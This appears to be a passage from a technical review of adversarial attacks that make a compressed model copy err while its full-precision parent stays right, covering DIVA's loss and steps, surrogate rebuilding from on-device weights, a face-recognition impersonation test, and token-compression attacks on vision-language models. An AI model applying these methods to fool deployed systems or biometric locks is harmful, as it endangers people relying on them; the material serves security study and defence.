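For ResNet-20 on CIFAR10, the top label had a probability of at least 0.8 on 462 of 500 agreeing images but on only 110 of 536 disagreements. Most disagreements are therefore close calls, as expected from the margin condition, but about a fifth are not. On CIFAR10, Hu and colleagues counted 226 disagreements with a margin above 0.95. By the condition, compression must have moved at least one probability by more than 0.475 on each of these images, so η is not small everywhere. All 226 came from 8-bit TensorFlow Lite copies. Hu and colleagues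 suggest that this tool shifts the decision boundary a long way in some regions, but they do not identify the cause.

They also tested shifted data, which differs systematically from the training data, such as foggy images or reviews from another website. They count 42 shifted test sets, but their tables list 38 shifted sets and four ordinary ones. In 241 of 294 comparisons (82%), the shifted set produced more disagreements than the ordinary one. One of the largest increases was for LeNet-1 with 8-bit TensorFlow Lite, from 14 disagreements on 10,000 ordinary digits to 542 on 10,000 foggy ones. The parent and the copy differed in accuracy by only 0.78 percentage points on the foggy digits.

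On the wildlife photographs, DenseNet-121 had 2,830 disagreements in the ordinary set and 14,279 in the set from new cameras. These counts can't be compared as directly, because the ordinary set contains 8,154 images and the new one must contain at least 14,279. Much of the increase may come from the larger set.

On CIFAR10 the pattern partly reverses. The 8-bit TensorFlow Lite copy of ResNet-20 had 456 disagreements on ordinary images, and only one of the 19 altered sets, glass blur, produced more. For the other CIFAR10 architecture, four of the 19 sets produced more disagreements than ordinary images did. Hu and colleagues don't explain this. With CoreML, the same ResNet-20 followed the expected pattern, with 181 disagreements on ordinary images and 754 under glass blur. Testers have good reason to try shifted data, but it doesn't reliably produce more disagreements than ordinary data.

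The compressed copy was more accurate than its parent in 86 of 292 comparisons. On zoom-blurred images, the CoreML copy of ResNet-20 was 1.98 percentage points more accurate than its parent and disagreed with it on 392 of 10,000 images, so the copy was right and the parent wrong on at least 198 of them. Retraining the parent on the disagreements mostly replaced them with new ones.

### Recent figures for language models

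Khan and T's study has some of the most recent rates. They rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B in groups of 128, each with its own scale:

| Bits | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the 8-bit copy's |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.5% | – |
| 6 | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 32.4% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 50.6% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 74.3% |

The 8-bit copy itself differed from the 16-bit parent on 5.0% of questions, while their accuracies were 0.1 points apart. The 6-bit copy was slightly more accurate than the 8-bit one but still changed nearly one answer in six. Copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a model almost three times the size, changed fewer answers (9.8% at 6 bits and 18.5% at 5 bits). These rates probably overstate what users of larger models would see. Khan and T used plain rounding, while common deployment methods choose the rounded values more carefully and lose less accuracy at the same number of bits.

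Close calls explain only some of these changes. On one question about theories of foreign policy, the 8-bit copy gave its answer a probability of 0.855, but the 6-bit copy gave that answer only 0.238. The other three options shared the remaining 0.762, so at least one of them was now more probable. The 6-bit copy still tended to diverge most from the 8-bit copy on questions where the 8-bit copy was unsure. The 3-bit copy was close to guessing, so it tended to diverge most on questions that the 8-bit copy answered confidently. At 3 bits, η is so large that the margin condition rules out almost nothing.

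A tester can also estimate the rate from the total variation, which is the amount of probability that compression moves from some answers to others, averaged over inputs. In the digit example, the copy moved 0.04 from "4" to "9", so the total variation on that image was 0.04. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small models that choose from a fixed list of options in a single pass, divides the share of changed answers by the average total variation. For rounded weights the ratio had a median of 0.92, and the paper cites a median of 1.05 from earlier work on 802 copies of 19 language models. Both ratios are close to 1, so if compression moves 4% of the probability on average, about 4% of answers will change. The rule worked poorly for pruned copies, which are made by deleting parts of the model.

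A copy that rarely disagrees with its parent on unaltered inputs can still be easy to attack. The face-recognition parent that Hao and colleagues built was 99.4% accurate and its 8-bit copy 99.0%, so the two could disagree on at most 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6% of unaltered faces. Their gradient attack still succeeded on 98% of 450 test faces, making the copy err while the parent stayed right.

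## Crafting the input with gradients from both models

The attack behind that 98% is DIVA (Differential Evasive Attack), which Hao and colleagues published in 2022. It needs the weights of both models, and it differs from PGD mainly in the quantity it tries to raise. PGD raises the copy's loss, while DIVA raises the gap between the two models' confidence in the correct label:

L(x) = p(x) − c · q(x)

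Here p(x) is the probability the parent assigns to the correct label on image x, and q(x) is the probability the copy assigns to it. The weight on the copy's term, c, is 1 by default, which makes the loss equal to the confidence delta. On the pineapple image, the attack raised the delta from 0.015 to at least 0.553.

A high loss doesn't guarantee success, since both models can be right despite a large delta. But when c = 1 and the loss is above 0.5, the parent must be right, because p is also above 0.5.

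### One step of the attack

DIVA climbs this loss with the same small signed steps as PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇p(xₜ) − c · ∇q(xₜ) ) )

One iteration goes as follows:

1. Run the current image through both models to get p and q.
2. Work backwards through the parent to find how p would change with each pixel value, and through the copy to find how q would change. In the copy, this gradient passes through simulated rounding with a straight-through estimator.
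3. Subtract c times the copy's gradient from the parent's.
4. Raise each pixel value by one step where the result is positive, and lower it by one step where it is negative.
5. Apply the projection Π, as in PGD.

Three invented pixel values show how the two gradients combine when c = 1:

| Pixel value | Parent's gradient | Copy's gradient | Difference | DIVA's step | PGD's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
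| A | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | −0.0009 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | +1 | −1 |
| C | 0.0003 | −0.0005 | 0.0008 | +1 | +1 |

Both attacks lower A because doing so greatly reduces the copy's confidence and only slightly reduces the parent's. Both raise C because doing so increases the parent's confidence and reduces the copy's. They differ only on B, where a lower value would reduce the parent's confidence three times as much as the copy's. PGD lowers B anyway because it uses only the copy's gradient. DIVA raises B, which increases the copy's confidence a little and the parent's more.

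DIVA differs from PGD only at pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign and the parent's gradient is more than c times as large as the copy's. If c is very large, there are no such values, and DIVA becomes PGD on the copy. With c = 0, the loss no longer includes the copy, and the attack only makes the parent more confident.

Hao and colleagues ran DIVA and PGD with the same bound of 8, step size of 1 and limit of 20 steps. Both attacks start from the unaltered photograph because a random start is less effective when the attacker makes only one attempt. The photograph's pixel values are whole numbers and each step changes them by exactly 1, so the result is still an ordinary 8-bit image, and saving it doesn't round the noise away. DIVA computes gradients through two networks, but on their server the two attacks ran at almost the same speed, about one second per step.

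### A toy classifier

Suppose the parent is a two-input classifier with score 0.34x₁ − 0.26x₂, and a positive score is the correct answer. Rounding the weights to the nearest 0.1 gives a copy with score 0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂. On the input (1.2, 1.0), the parent scores 0.148 and the copy scores 0.060, so both are right.

To lower the copy's score, an attacker reduces x₁ and raises x₂. After moving each by t, the input is (1.2 − t, 1.0 + t), and both scores have fallen by 0.6t:

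| t | Parent's score | Copy's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.148 | 0.060 | Both right |
| 0.1 | 0.088 | 0 | Copy on its boundary |
| 0.2 | 0.028 | −0.060 | Only the copy wrong |
| 0.3 | −0.032 | −0.120 | Both wrong |

The copy's prediction flips once t passes 0.1, and the parent's flips only once t passes about 0.247, so a differential attack has to stop between those values. PGD with a bound of 0.3 continues to the edge of the bound because nothing in its loss makes it stop sooner, and both models then misclassify the input.

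With raw scores in place of probabilities, DIVA's loss at c = 1 is 0.04x₁ + 0.04x₂, so the signed step is (+, +) and raises both inputs. The parent's score rises slightly, but the copy's score doesn't change, since 0.3t − 0.3t = 0, so the copy never flips, however many steps the attacker takes. At c = 2 the loss is −0.26x₁ + 0.34x₂, so the step is (−, +) and the copy flips. But this is PGD's direction, and it never changes, so the attack also overshoots at t = 0.3 unless the attacker checks the parent and stops in time.

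DIVA's default of c = 1 works much better in the real attack, where the loss contains probabilities, than this evidence suggests.

### Why c = 1 can work in a deep network

A model turns its raw scores into probabilities, and the conversion is nearly flat at both ends. When the model gives the correct label a probability p, the gradient of that probability is

∇p = p(1 − p) · ∇(log-odds of the correct label)

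The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), compare the correct label's probability with the combined probability of all other labels. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only 0.0099 when p is 99%. A very confident parent therefore contributes almost nothing to the combined gradient, and the copy's term determines the direction of most steps. When the parent's confidence starts to fall, its factor grows and its term counteracts the drop more strongly.

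The pineapple photograph started this way. The copy gave the correct label a probability of 98.5%, so its factor was about 0.015. The parent gave it 100.0%, which must be at least 99.95% before rounding, so its factor was at most 0.0005. The copy's factor was therefore at least about 30 times the parent's. If the log-odds gradients were of similar size, DIVA's first steps were close to PGD's even though c was 1.

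The toy shows the same effect if both models are more confident. Multiply all the scores by 20, which leaves every decision boundary where it was, and convert them to probabilities. With c = 1 and steps of 0.05, DIVA now goes like this:

| t | Parent's probability | Copy's probability | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 76.9% | (−, +) |
| 0.05 | 91.4% | 64.6% | (−, +) |
| 0.10 | 85.3% | 50.0% | (−, +) |
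| 0.15 | 76.1% | 35.4% | (−, +) |
| 0.20 | 63.6% | 23.1% | (+, −) |

At t = 0.20 the parent's factor now exceeds the copy's, so the attack reverses direction. It then alternates between 0.15 and 0.20 without a preset stopping point, and at both points the parent is right and the copy is wrong.

A larger c makes the attack turn back later. With c = 2 and the same bound of 0.3, the toy attack reaches t = 0.25, where the parent is briefly wrong too. It then settles at two points. At one, the copy's probability is 14% and the parent's is only 51%; at the other, they are 18% and 59%. A larger c therefore lowers the copy's probability further but leaves the parent closer to a wrong answer.

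This explanation follows from the formula. Hao and colleagues don't test it directly, but their results with different values of c fit it.

### Results on quantised copies

The test used 3,000 preselected photographs, about three for each ImageNet category. DIVA's top-1 success rate against the 8-bit copies was 92.3% to 97%, depending on the architecture, compared with 30.2% to 50.9% for PGD. DIVA's top-5 success rate was 2.6 to 4.2 times PGD's.

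PGD raised the average confidence delta from about 7.9 points to between 18.6 and 25, and DIVA raised it to between 56.6 and 72.4. DIVA should do well on this measure because it maximises exactly this quantity when c = 1. The top-1 rate is better evidence because neither attack optimises it directly.

The cost to the attacker is a slightly lower success rate against the copy alone:

| Architecture | PGD | DIVA, c = 1 | DIVA, c = 10 |
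|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| MobileNet | 98.7% | 95.1% | 98.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 98.4% | 96.7% | 97.7% |

With c = 10, DIVA's shortfall against PGD shrank to about one point or less.

Hao and colleagues also tracked both attacks step by step on ResNet50. DIVA was ahead from the first step and reached a top-1 rate of 96.9% on step 11, while PGD levelled off at 40.8% on step 7. In the toy example, PGD fails only because it moves too far, so it succeeds at first and then stops succeeding. If overshooting were the main problem on photographs, we would expect PGD's rate to rise and then fall. The plateau suggests that PGD often changes the parent's prediction within the first few steps, and that its direction is wrong as well as its distance.

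Two other attacks that also ignore the parent did no better than PGD. Averaged over the three architectures, PGD had a top-1 rate of 40.6%. Momentum PGD, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction, had 39.4%, and Carlini and Wagner's CW attack had 25.5%. A more telling baseline would be PGD that runs the parent after every step and stops as soon as only the copy is wrong. Hao and colleagues don't describe such a test, so it is hard to say how much of DIVA's advantage comes from the second gradient and how much an attacker could get just by checking the parent's prediction.

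PGD's rate is also rather high for an attack that doesn't try to avoid misleading the parent. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) reported that adversarial inputs transfer very poorly between full-precision models and their quantised versions. On the ResNet50 pair, PGD misled both models on more than half the photographs, so "very poorly" would be too strong there. But DIVA probably exploits whatever stops the rest from transferring.

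### The choice of c

Hao and colleagues tried six values of c: 0, 0.001, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10. The best value varied with the architecture. ResNet50's top-1 rate peaked at 96.9% with c = 10, MobileNet's at 94.4% with c = 1, and DenseNet121's at 97.7% with c = 0.1. They chose 1 as the default because it gave the highest average.

More surprisingly, the choice seems to matter little. They describe the success rates as relatively high for every value they tried from 0.001 to 1. The factor p(1 − p) may explain why the attack still works at 0.001, where the copy's gradient counts for only a thousandth of its normal weight. The attack can begin by making the parent even more confident, which shrinks the parent's gradient until a thousandth of the copy's outweighs it.

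At the other end, c = 10 rarely misled the parent, though it might be expected to behave like PGD and expose the attack. On ResNet50 it misled the copy while the parent was still right on 96.9% of the photographs, and both models were wrong on only about 0.7%, which puts the copy's total at 97.6%. The same factor can explain this. Once the copy's probability for the correct label is down to 1%, its factor is 0.0099, or 0.099 after multiplying by 10. A parent at 70% has a factor of 0.21, so its term is larger than the copy's.

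An attacker can therefore use DIVA on a new pair of models without much tuning. This may not always hold, since the wrong c fails completely in the toy example with raw scores. When both models are unsure of the correct label, their factors are nearly equal, and with c = 1 their gradients could largely cancel. Such cases were probably rare in the tests, which used only photographs that every model labelled correctly.

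All these rates come from one group's models. Hao and colleagues have published their code, with separate scripts for DIVA and PGD on quantised and pruned copies, but no other group seems to have published a replication.

### Pruned copies

The same attack works on pruned copies with no change to the loss. Hao and colleagues report a success rate of at least 97.8% for every pruned copy, including those they also quantised, on both the top-1 and top-5 measures.

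PGD came much closer to matching DIVA on pruned copies than on quantised ones. Both attacks misled every pruned copy on all the photographs, and PGD usually left the parent's answer intact. Hao and colleagues suggest that pruning changes the weights more drastically than 8-bit rounding, so the two models differ more. Before any attack, the average confidence delta was 10 to 36.1 points for pruned pairs, against 7.9 for quantised ones, and natural disagreement was also far more frequent. In the toy example, the two models' boundaries are so far apart that an input pushed across the copy's boundary usually doesn't reach the parent's.

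DIVA still has some advantage. It raised the confidence delta by 8.3 to 16 points more than PGD, and its top-5 rate was significantly higher in most settings. On copies that were both pruned and quantised, it misled the copy on 98% to 99.7% of the photographs, compared with 98.4% to 99.7% for PGD, so trying to keep the parent correct barely reduced its success against the copy. But an attacker who can't get the parent's weights loses much less by using plain PGD on a pruned copy than on a quantised one. For a tester, this means that an ordinary single-model attack is quite informative about a pruned copy but much less so about a quantised one.

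### How far apart the models are on the pineapple image

Hao and colleagues picture the copy's decision boundary as a coarser version of the parent's, with small pockets between the two where the models disagree. The inputs DIVA finds need not leave both models nearly undecided, since the margin condition rules this out for the pineapple image.

The difference between two labels' raw scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The parent gave "pineapple" 76.1% and "cairn" at most 23.9%, so its score for "pineapple" was higher by at least ln(0.761 / 0.239) ≈ 1.16. The copy gave "cairn" 79.2% and "pineapple" at most 20.8%, so its score for "cairn" was higher by at least ln(0.792 / 0.208) ≈ 1.34. The difference between the two scores therefore changed by at least 1.16 + 1.34, or about 2.5, from parent to copy, which means at least one of the two scores must have changed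 by about 1.25 or more.

The attack clearly drove the models' probabilities apart, but its effect on their raw scores is less clear. On the unaltered photograph, the parent's 100.0% means log-odds of at least 7.6, while the copy's 98.5% means about 4.2. If no raw score differs by more than η, the log-odds can't differ by more than 2η, so some score already differed by at least about 1.7 before the attack. Nobody would have noticed, because both models were close to certain. The 1.7 and the 1.25 are both lower limits, so they don't show whether the gap in raw scores grew or shrank. The attack may have widened it, or may mostly have moved the image to a place where an existing gap is enough to make the models' answers differ.

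There is some evidence that attacks widen the difference between the two models. Hao and colleagues took 1,000 images of handwritten 0s and 1,000 of handwritten 2s, reduced the values in each model's second-to-last layer to two dimensions, and plotted them. The two models' points differed only subtly on unaltered images. The DIVA attack pushed the 0s toward the 2s in both models, but further in the compressed copy. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a two-dimensional plot leaves out a lot.

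*Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes a mechanism that would have this effect. It found that quantised networks amplify the error an attack introduces, and amplify it more with fewer bits. On unaltered images, its networks kept most of their accuracy until they were reduced to 4 bits. Under a one-step attack with a bound of 8, accuracy had already fallen at 5 bits, by 25.3% on one network and 9.2% on the other. The experiment compares accuracies under an ordinary attack, not answers on the same image, but it suggests that parent and copy behave less alike on attacked images than on natural ones.

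By contrast, the gap is tiny in the case studied by Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*. They ran a single model, with the same 32-bit weights, on different mathematical libraries such as Intel MKL, Nvidia CUDA and Apple Accelerate. The libraries add numbers in different orders, and because computers round after each addition, the order affects the last digits of the result. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of random numbers gives differences of about 6 · 10⁻¹⁰.

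A difference that small can change an answer only where the model's top two scores are almost tied, so the search has to find such a point. It first moves the image close to a decision boundary on one library, over 2,000 iterations. It then assigns each library a different target label and follows the average of their gradients for up to 3,000 more iterations. Möller and colleagues call this a tug-of-war, because the opposing gradients hold the image near the boundary. They also round the image to valid 8-bit pixel values before computing each gradient, because the search otherwise drifts to points that no image file can represent. They found such inputs across six libraries.

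DIVA and the tug-of-war both push the outputs of two versions of a model in opposite directions, but only DIVA tries to keep one version's prediction correct. DIVA's search can also be far less precise. In at most 20 steps, it usually produced an image on which the two models' outputs differed widely, whereas the tug-of-war may need thousands of iterations to find an image on which they barely differ.

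### Earlier attacks that spare one model

Before DIVA, *Friend-safe adversarial examples in an evasion attack on a deep neural network*, which Kwon, Yoon and Choi presented at a conference in 2017, described an attack designed to mislead one model but not another. Its example is a battlefield where friendly and enemy machines see the same objects, and an army might want to alter a sign so that the enemy's classifier misreads it but its own doesn't. In tests on handwritten digits, the method always misled the enemy classifier and never misled the friendly one.

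*Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), a survey, describes a later version for faces. It looks for an altered image x′ that the friendly model still labels correctly and the enemy model doesn't, which are the same conditions as for a differential attack. It does so by minimising a sum of three terms:

L = L_friend + L_enemy + L_distortion

The friend's term keeps the friendly model right, the enemy's term makes the enemy model wrong, and the distortion term keeps the altered image close to the original. DIVA has two terms that correspond to the friend's and the enemy's, but it replaces the distortion term with a fixed bound on the change, which it never exceeds to get a better result.

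The idea of a joint loss therefore predates DIVA by about five years. Hao and colleagues extended it to a model and its own compressed copy, which are harder to separate than two unrelated classifiers because the copy inherits most of its parent's behaviour. An attacker also has a reason to target this pair, since operators debug on the parent. The earlier method scored perfectly on digits, but it dealt with ten easy classes and had no fixed limit on how much it could change each pixel, so those scores don't make it the stronger method.

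### Successors on vision-language models

In 2026 two groups pursued the same goal for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Such a model cuts an image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that the language part of the model processes together with the words of the question. Because images produce many tokens, some systems save computation by ranking them by importance and discarding most of them. This compression doesn't change the model's weights, so the "parent" is the model using all its tokens, and the "copy" is the same model with compression switched on.

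Operators face much the same risk as with a quantised copy. A system may compress the image's tokens only when it is busy, so an engineer who later reruns the image with all the tokens gets the right answer.

*Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an attack objective that is nearly the same as DIVA's loss. The attacker maximises the change in the compressed model's answer minus λ times the change in the uncompressed model's answer. The weight λ is on the uncompressed model's term instead of the compressed model's, where DIVA puts its weight c, and the reference is the model's own answer to the original image instead of the true label.

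Gradient ascent can't optimize this objective directly, because keeping or discarding a token is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient. The attack instead targets the importance ranking that determines which tokens are kept. It alters only the patches that the model ranks least important, scrambling their content and moving them to the top of the ranking. The compressed model then discards the important patches and keeps the scrambled ones, while the uncompressed model retains the important patches unaltered, so later layers can still use them.

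An experiment with random noise supports this account. Noise hurt the compressed model more than the uncompressed one. But when Zhang and colleagues made the compressed model rank the noisy image's tokens in the same order as the clean image's, accuracy returned nearly to normal, which shows that most of the loss came from the noise changing which tokens the model kept.

These are some of their results on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object appears in an image, with a compression method that keeps 20% of the tokens:

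| Model | Compression | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Off | 97.8% | 92.0% |
| LLaVA | On | 88.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Off | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | On | 82.0% | 6.1% |

An ordinary attack on the uncompressed LLaVA cut its accuracy to 12.1% with compression off and 12.7% with it on, so the attack's effect was visible even without compression, as is often the case with PGD. The selective attack also depends on altering only the unimportant patches. The uncompressed LLaVA kept 94% of its original accuracy under that restriction, but only 82% when the attack could alter the whole image.

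The perturbation bound in these tests was 32, four times DIVA's, and noise of that size is easier to see. The table also compares overall accuracies, which don't show whether the same questions went from right to wrong.

*Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both points. It counts an attack as successful only if both versions answered correctly before it and only the compressed one is wrong after it, which is the equivalent of the top-1 success rate. The paper's attack, CIRA, has a bound of 4. It also needs less access, since it uses only the model's image encoder and doesn't require the question, the compression method or the exact number of tokens that will survive.

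CIRA has two terms, with roles similar to those of DIVA's. One reverses the importance ranking, so that the tokens the model would have kept rank lowest. The other preserves the content of those tokens, so that the uncompressed model can still use it. Averaged over three sets of questions and four compression methods, CIRA caused errors in the compressed LLaVA alone in 20.35% of cases and misled the uncompressed model in 6.92%. The success rate rose with heavier compression, from 12.04% when 192 tokens were kept to 28.78% when only 32 were.

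The preserving term limits errors in the uncompressed model. When it was removed for one compression method, those errors rose from 6.92% to 23.10%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 18.22% to 17.04%. Without the ranking term, the success rate fell to 3.68%.

Li and colleagues also ran the attack from *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, and it succeeded in only 3.24% of cases. The stricter measure can't explain so large a drop. In the table above, the attacked LLaVA answered 92.0% of questions correctly with compression off and 36.3% with it on, so only the compressed version was wrong on at least 55.6% of questions. Excluding every question that either version might have got wrong before the attack still leaves at least 42%. Li and colleagues measured between 2.3% and 4.5% with the same model, question set and compression method.

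The difference more likely comes from the set-up. Zhang and colleagues allowed much larger changes and tailored each image to a known compression setting, while Li and colleagues reused one image for every method and every number of tokens. If so, the older attack is powerful when the attacker knows the victim's exact compression setting and weak otherwise. Neither paper tests quantised or pruned weights, so although they extend DIVA's goal to newer models, they don't show how well DIVA itself would work on them.

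## Attacking without the parent's weights, and on real devices

DIVA as described so far needs the weights of both models, but an attacker who buys a phone gets only the compressed model. Hao and colleagues have the attacker use the compressed model to train a full-precision surrogate for the parent.

### Rebuilding the parent from the copy

The procedure has five steps:

1. Read each layer's integer weights, scale and zero-point from the model on the device.
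2. Turn the integers back into real numbers with r = S(q − Z), and build a version of the copy with simulated rounding, which provides gradients. Hao and colleagues report that this version keeps the copy's accuracy without further training.
3. Create a full-precision network with the same architecture. Its starting weights are public pre-trained ones where these exist, and otherwise the copy's own.
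4. Train that network by distillation, with the copy as teacher, until its labels and probabilities come close to the copy's.
5. Run DIVA with the surrogate in the parent's place.

Step 2 alone can't recover the parent, because nothing in the file reveals what rounding removed.

For step 4, Hao and colleagues used 12,811 images, 1% of ImageNet's training set. The attacker's images did not overlap with the 20,000 images used to fine-tune the parent or with the test photographs, because both of those sets came from ImageNet's validation set.

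Inputs made with the surrogate parent had a top-1 success rate of 71.1% to 96.2%, depending on the architecture, compared with 92.3% to 97% for inputs made with the real parent. Using the surrogate therefore lowers the success rate by anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points.

These rates probably overstate the method's effectiveness. Each parent began as a public ImageNet model from TensorFlow's collection, and where possible the surrogate started from public weights in the same collection, so the two models were closely related before the attacker trained anything. The attacker would not have this advantage against a parent trained from scratch on private data, and the paper doesn't test that case.

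Imitating the copy is also a slightly odd way to produce a good substitute for the parent. A perfect imitation would assign the same probabilities as the copy to every image, so with c = 1 DIVA's loss would be zero everywhere and give the attack no direction. The surrogate has to differ from the copy in roughly the way the parent does. Its full-precision weights and starting point presumably cause this difference, though Hao and colleagues don't discuss it.

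The toy classifier from the previous section shows which errors in a surrogate matter. There the copy flips once t passes 0.1, and the parent once t passes about 0.247. Here are two possible surrogates:

| Surrogate's score | Surrogate flips at | Range the attacker would trust | Real parent in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33x₁ − 0.28x₂ | t ≈ 0.19 | 0.1 to 0.19 | Always right |
| 0.36x₁ − 0.24x₂ | t = 0.32 | 0.1 to 0.32 | Wrong above 0.247 |

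A surrogate that is too similar to the copy does little harm, because it makes the attacker more cautious than necessary, but one that differs from the copy more than the parent does leads the attacker to overshoot and mislead the parent as well. Training the surrogate to imitate the copy makes the first error more likely than the second, which may be part of why the method works.

### With neither model's weights

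Some attackers can see only the copy's outputs. For this case, Hao and colleagues use two surrogates. The attacker trains a full-precision network on the copy's outputs, as before, then quantises and retrains it to get a surrogate for the copy. The attacker then runs DIVA on the two surrogates, hoping that the resulting images also make the real copy disagree with its parent.

They did so 30.3% to 77.2% of the time by the top-1 measure, which was still better than PGD, but only 17.6% to 21% of the time by the stricter top-5 measure, which was worse than PGD. The comparison may be unfair to DIVA, because the paper describes its PGD baseline as an attack on the copy itself. If that holds here too, PGD used the copy's real gradients, which black-box DIVA didn't have.

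Inaccurate surrogates hurt a differential attack more than an ordinary one. An attacker who only wants the copy to misclassify the image can make up for a poor surrogate by pushing the image further than seems necessary. In the toy example, an attacker who isn't sure whether the copy flips at 0.1 or 0.15 can go to 0.3. A differential attacker has to stop before 0.247, where the parent flips too. The image must land between the two boundaries, and each surrogate makes one of them uncertain.

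Another weakness of the stand-in for the copy is that it is made by rounding the surrogate's weights, not the parent's. On a grid with steps of 0.01, a parent weight of 0.347 rounds up to 0.35, but if the surrogate's version of that weight is 0.343, it rounds down to 0.34. The errors have opposite signs, so the two surrogates may disagree on different inputs than the real models do. A success rate of up to 77.2% suggests that the two sets of inputs still overlap a good deal.

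An attacker who can query the copy could also discard any image that fails to mislead it. This would waste fewer attempts, but the attacker still wouldn't know whether the parent classifies the remaining images correctly. Hao and colleagues don't describe such a filter.

Black-box DIVA's advantage over PGD was smallest on MobileNet. Hao and colleagues attribute this to MobileNet's size. They argue that small networks tend to generalise worse, so an image that works on the surrogates is less likely to work on the originals. This is plausible, but they don't test it. MobileNet and its compressed copy also disagreed least often of the three pairs before any attack, so the attack may have had less difference to exploit. Three architectures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

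### Simulated rounding and real integer arithmetic

The integer model on a device gives no gradient, so even an attacker who has the copy's weights relies on a floating-point simulation of the rounding. The device runs integer kernels, routines that multiply and add whole numbers. The simulated gradient may be a poor guide to how these kernels behave, and the finished image may get a different answer on the device than in the simulation.

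*David and Goliath*, the 2024 study of 16-bit and 8-bit models for microcontrollers, shows that an exact gradient would help little. It estimated gradients for CIFAR10 classifiers by changing the input slightly and measuring the change in output. On average, 70.2% of the gradient entries were zero for the 32-bit model, 72.7% for the 16-bit model and 88.2% for the 8-bit model.

The models in that study run on TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's library for microcontrollers. Its format can use a different number of fractional bits for a layer's input, output and weights. An attacker who wants a gradient has to convert everything to 32-bit floating point first. *David and Goliath* treats this as an attack on a different model, from which the images then transfer. Hao and colleagues similarly rebuild the copy and call their method an attack on the copy. In both cases, the attack succeeds only if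 the images still work on the integer model.

Making adversarial images on a floating-point model and transferring them to the integer model can be much more effective than attacking the integer model directly. The study tested both approaches with the Square attack, which uses only a model's outputs. Attacking the 8-bit CIFAR10 model directly cut its accuracy from 87.5% to 82.3%, while images made on its 32-bit parent cut it to 29.9%.

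The study concludes that images lie further from the decision boundary as precision falls. On a classifier of coffee-plant diseases, for example, an attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change needed an overall change (the square root of the summed squared changes) of 25.56 at 8 bits and 7.15 at 32 bits. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) also finds that quantised networks require more distortion. If the copy's boundary were always further away than the parent's, a differential attacker would have difficulty making the two models disagree, because an image changed enough to mislead the copy would usually have misled the parent already.

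DIVA's results are hard to reconcile with that picture, at least for the models it attacked. Some of the extra distortion may arise only because these searches work poorly in flat regions, where small changes have no effect. Distance to the nearest boundary also matters less than it seems, since DIVA looks for a direction in which the copy's prediction changes before the parent's.

### The face-recognition test

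Hao and colleagues tested the step from simulation to integer kernels on face recognition. They used 11,640 photographs of 150 public figures from the PubFig collection. The parent was VGGFace, a face-recognition model with ResNet50's architecture, which they fine-tuned on 90% of the photographs. They then quantised it with further training on the same data. These are the two models mentioned earlier, with accuracies of 99.4% and 99.0%. For the attack, they chose three of the remaining photographs of each person, 450 in total, all of which both models identified correctly.

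This white-box attack used gradients from the parent and from the copy with simulated rounding. Hao and colleagues then converted the copy to an 8-bit integer model with TensorFlow Lite and ran it on the attacked images, so the 98% success rate given earlier holds for real integer arithmetic. In one example, the copy classified an image of Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence, while the parent still classified it as Cage with 93.4% confidence.

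The simulated gradient was good enough for this model, and the Cage example suggests why. By the calculation used for the pineapple, the difference between the raw scores for "Cage" and "Seinfeld" changed by at least 5.7 from parent to copy. An integer kernel that rounds a few values differently from the simulation is unlikely to undo a change that large. It would be much more likely to move an image back across the copy's boundary if the image had only just crossed it.

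The test ran on a machine in a research data centre, with eight 64-bit ARM cores and 62 GiB of memory, rather than on a phone. Its processor belongs to the same family as those in phones, so the test is a fair check of the integer arithmetic, but it doesn't cover a phone's camera, apps or specialised AI chips. The attackers also had the quantised model from their own training program, so the test didn't include extracting one from a product.

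To open a face-recognition lock, a burglar needs the copy to misidentify them as someone the lock admits. Hao and colleagues' targeted variant therefore adds a loss term that penalises the copy more the further its output is from full confidence in a chosen person. The result mentioned earlier, that errors narrowed to about eight people, is an average of 8.3 from a test on ten people.

The paper's wording could also mean that each face can pass for about eight particular others. The accompanying code lists successful attacks under each person's name, which would fit this reading too. On either reading, an attacker who needs one specific identity will usually fail. Hao and colleagues call the attack simple and expect it could be made more accurate.

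### From one copy to another

An attacker would like one image that works on all of a firm's compressed copies. Hao and colleagues didn't test this, because they attacked a single quantised copy of each parent. Their closest test was a black-box one, in which images made for one 8-bit model had to work on another 8-bit model with different weights. Copies can also differ in bit width, framework and chip, but the evidence on those differences comes from ordinary attacks, which don't try to avoid fooling the parent.

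Early results were discouraging for attackers. In 2019, *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* compared 32-bit classifiers with 1- to 4-bit versions. Of the one-step attack images that misled the 32-bit CIFAR10 model, only 31% also misled all four low-bit models. The paper attributes this to rounding, which can erase a small change, and to misalignment between the models' gradients. *David and Goliath* later gave the same two reasons.

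But those low-bit models were not compressed copies in the sense used here. The paper quantised during training and appears to have trained each network separately, so the networks had less in common than a parent and its copy do. *TREND* (2020), which also used CIFAR10, found that attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. Models that reduce each colour channel of the image to 1 or 2 bits were hard to mislead with images made on other models.

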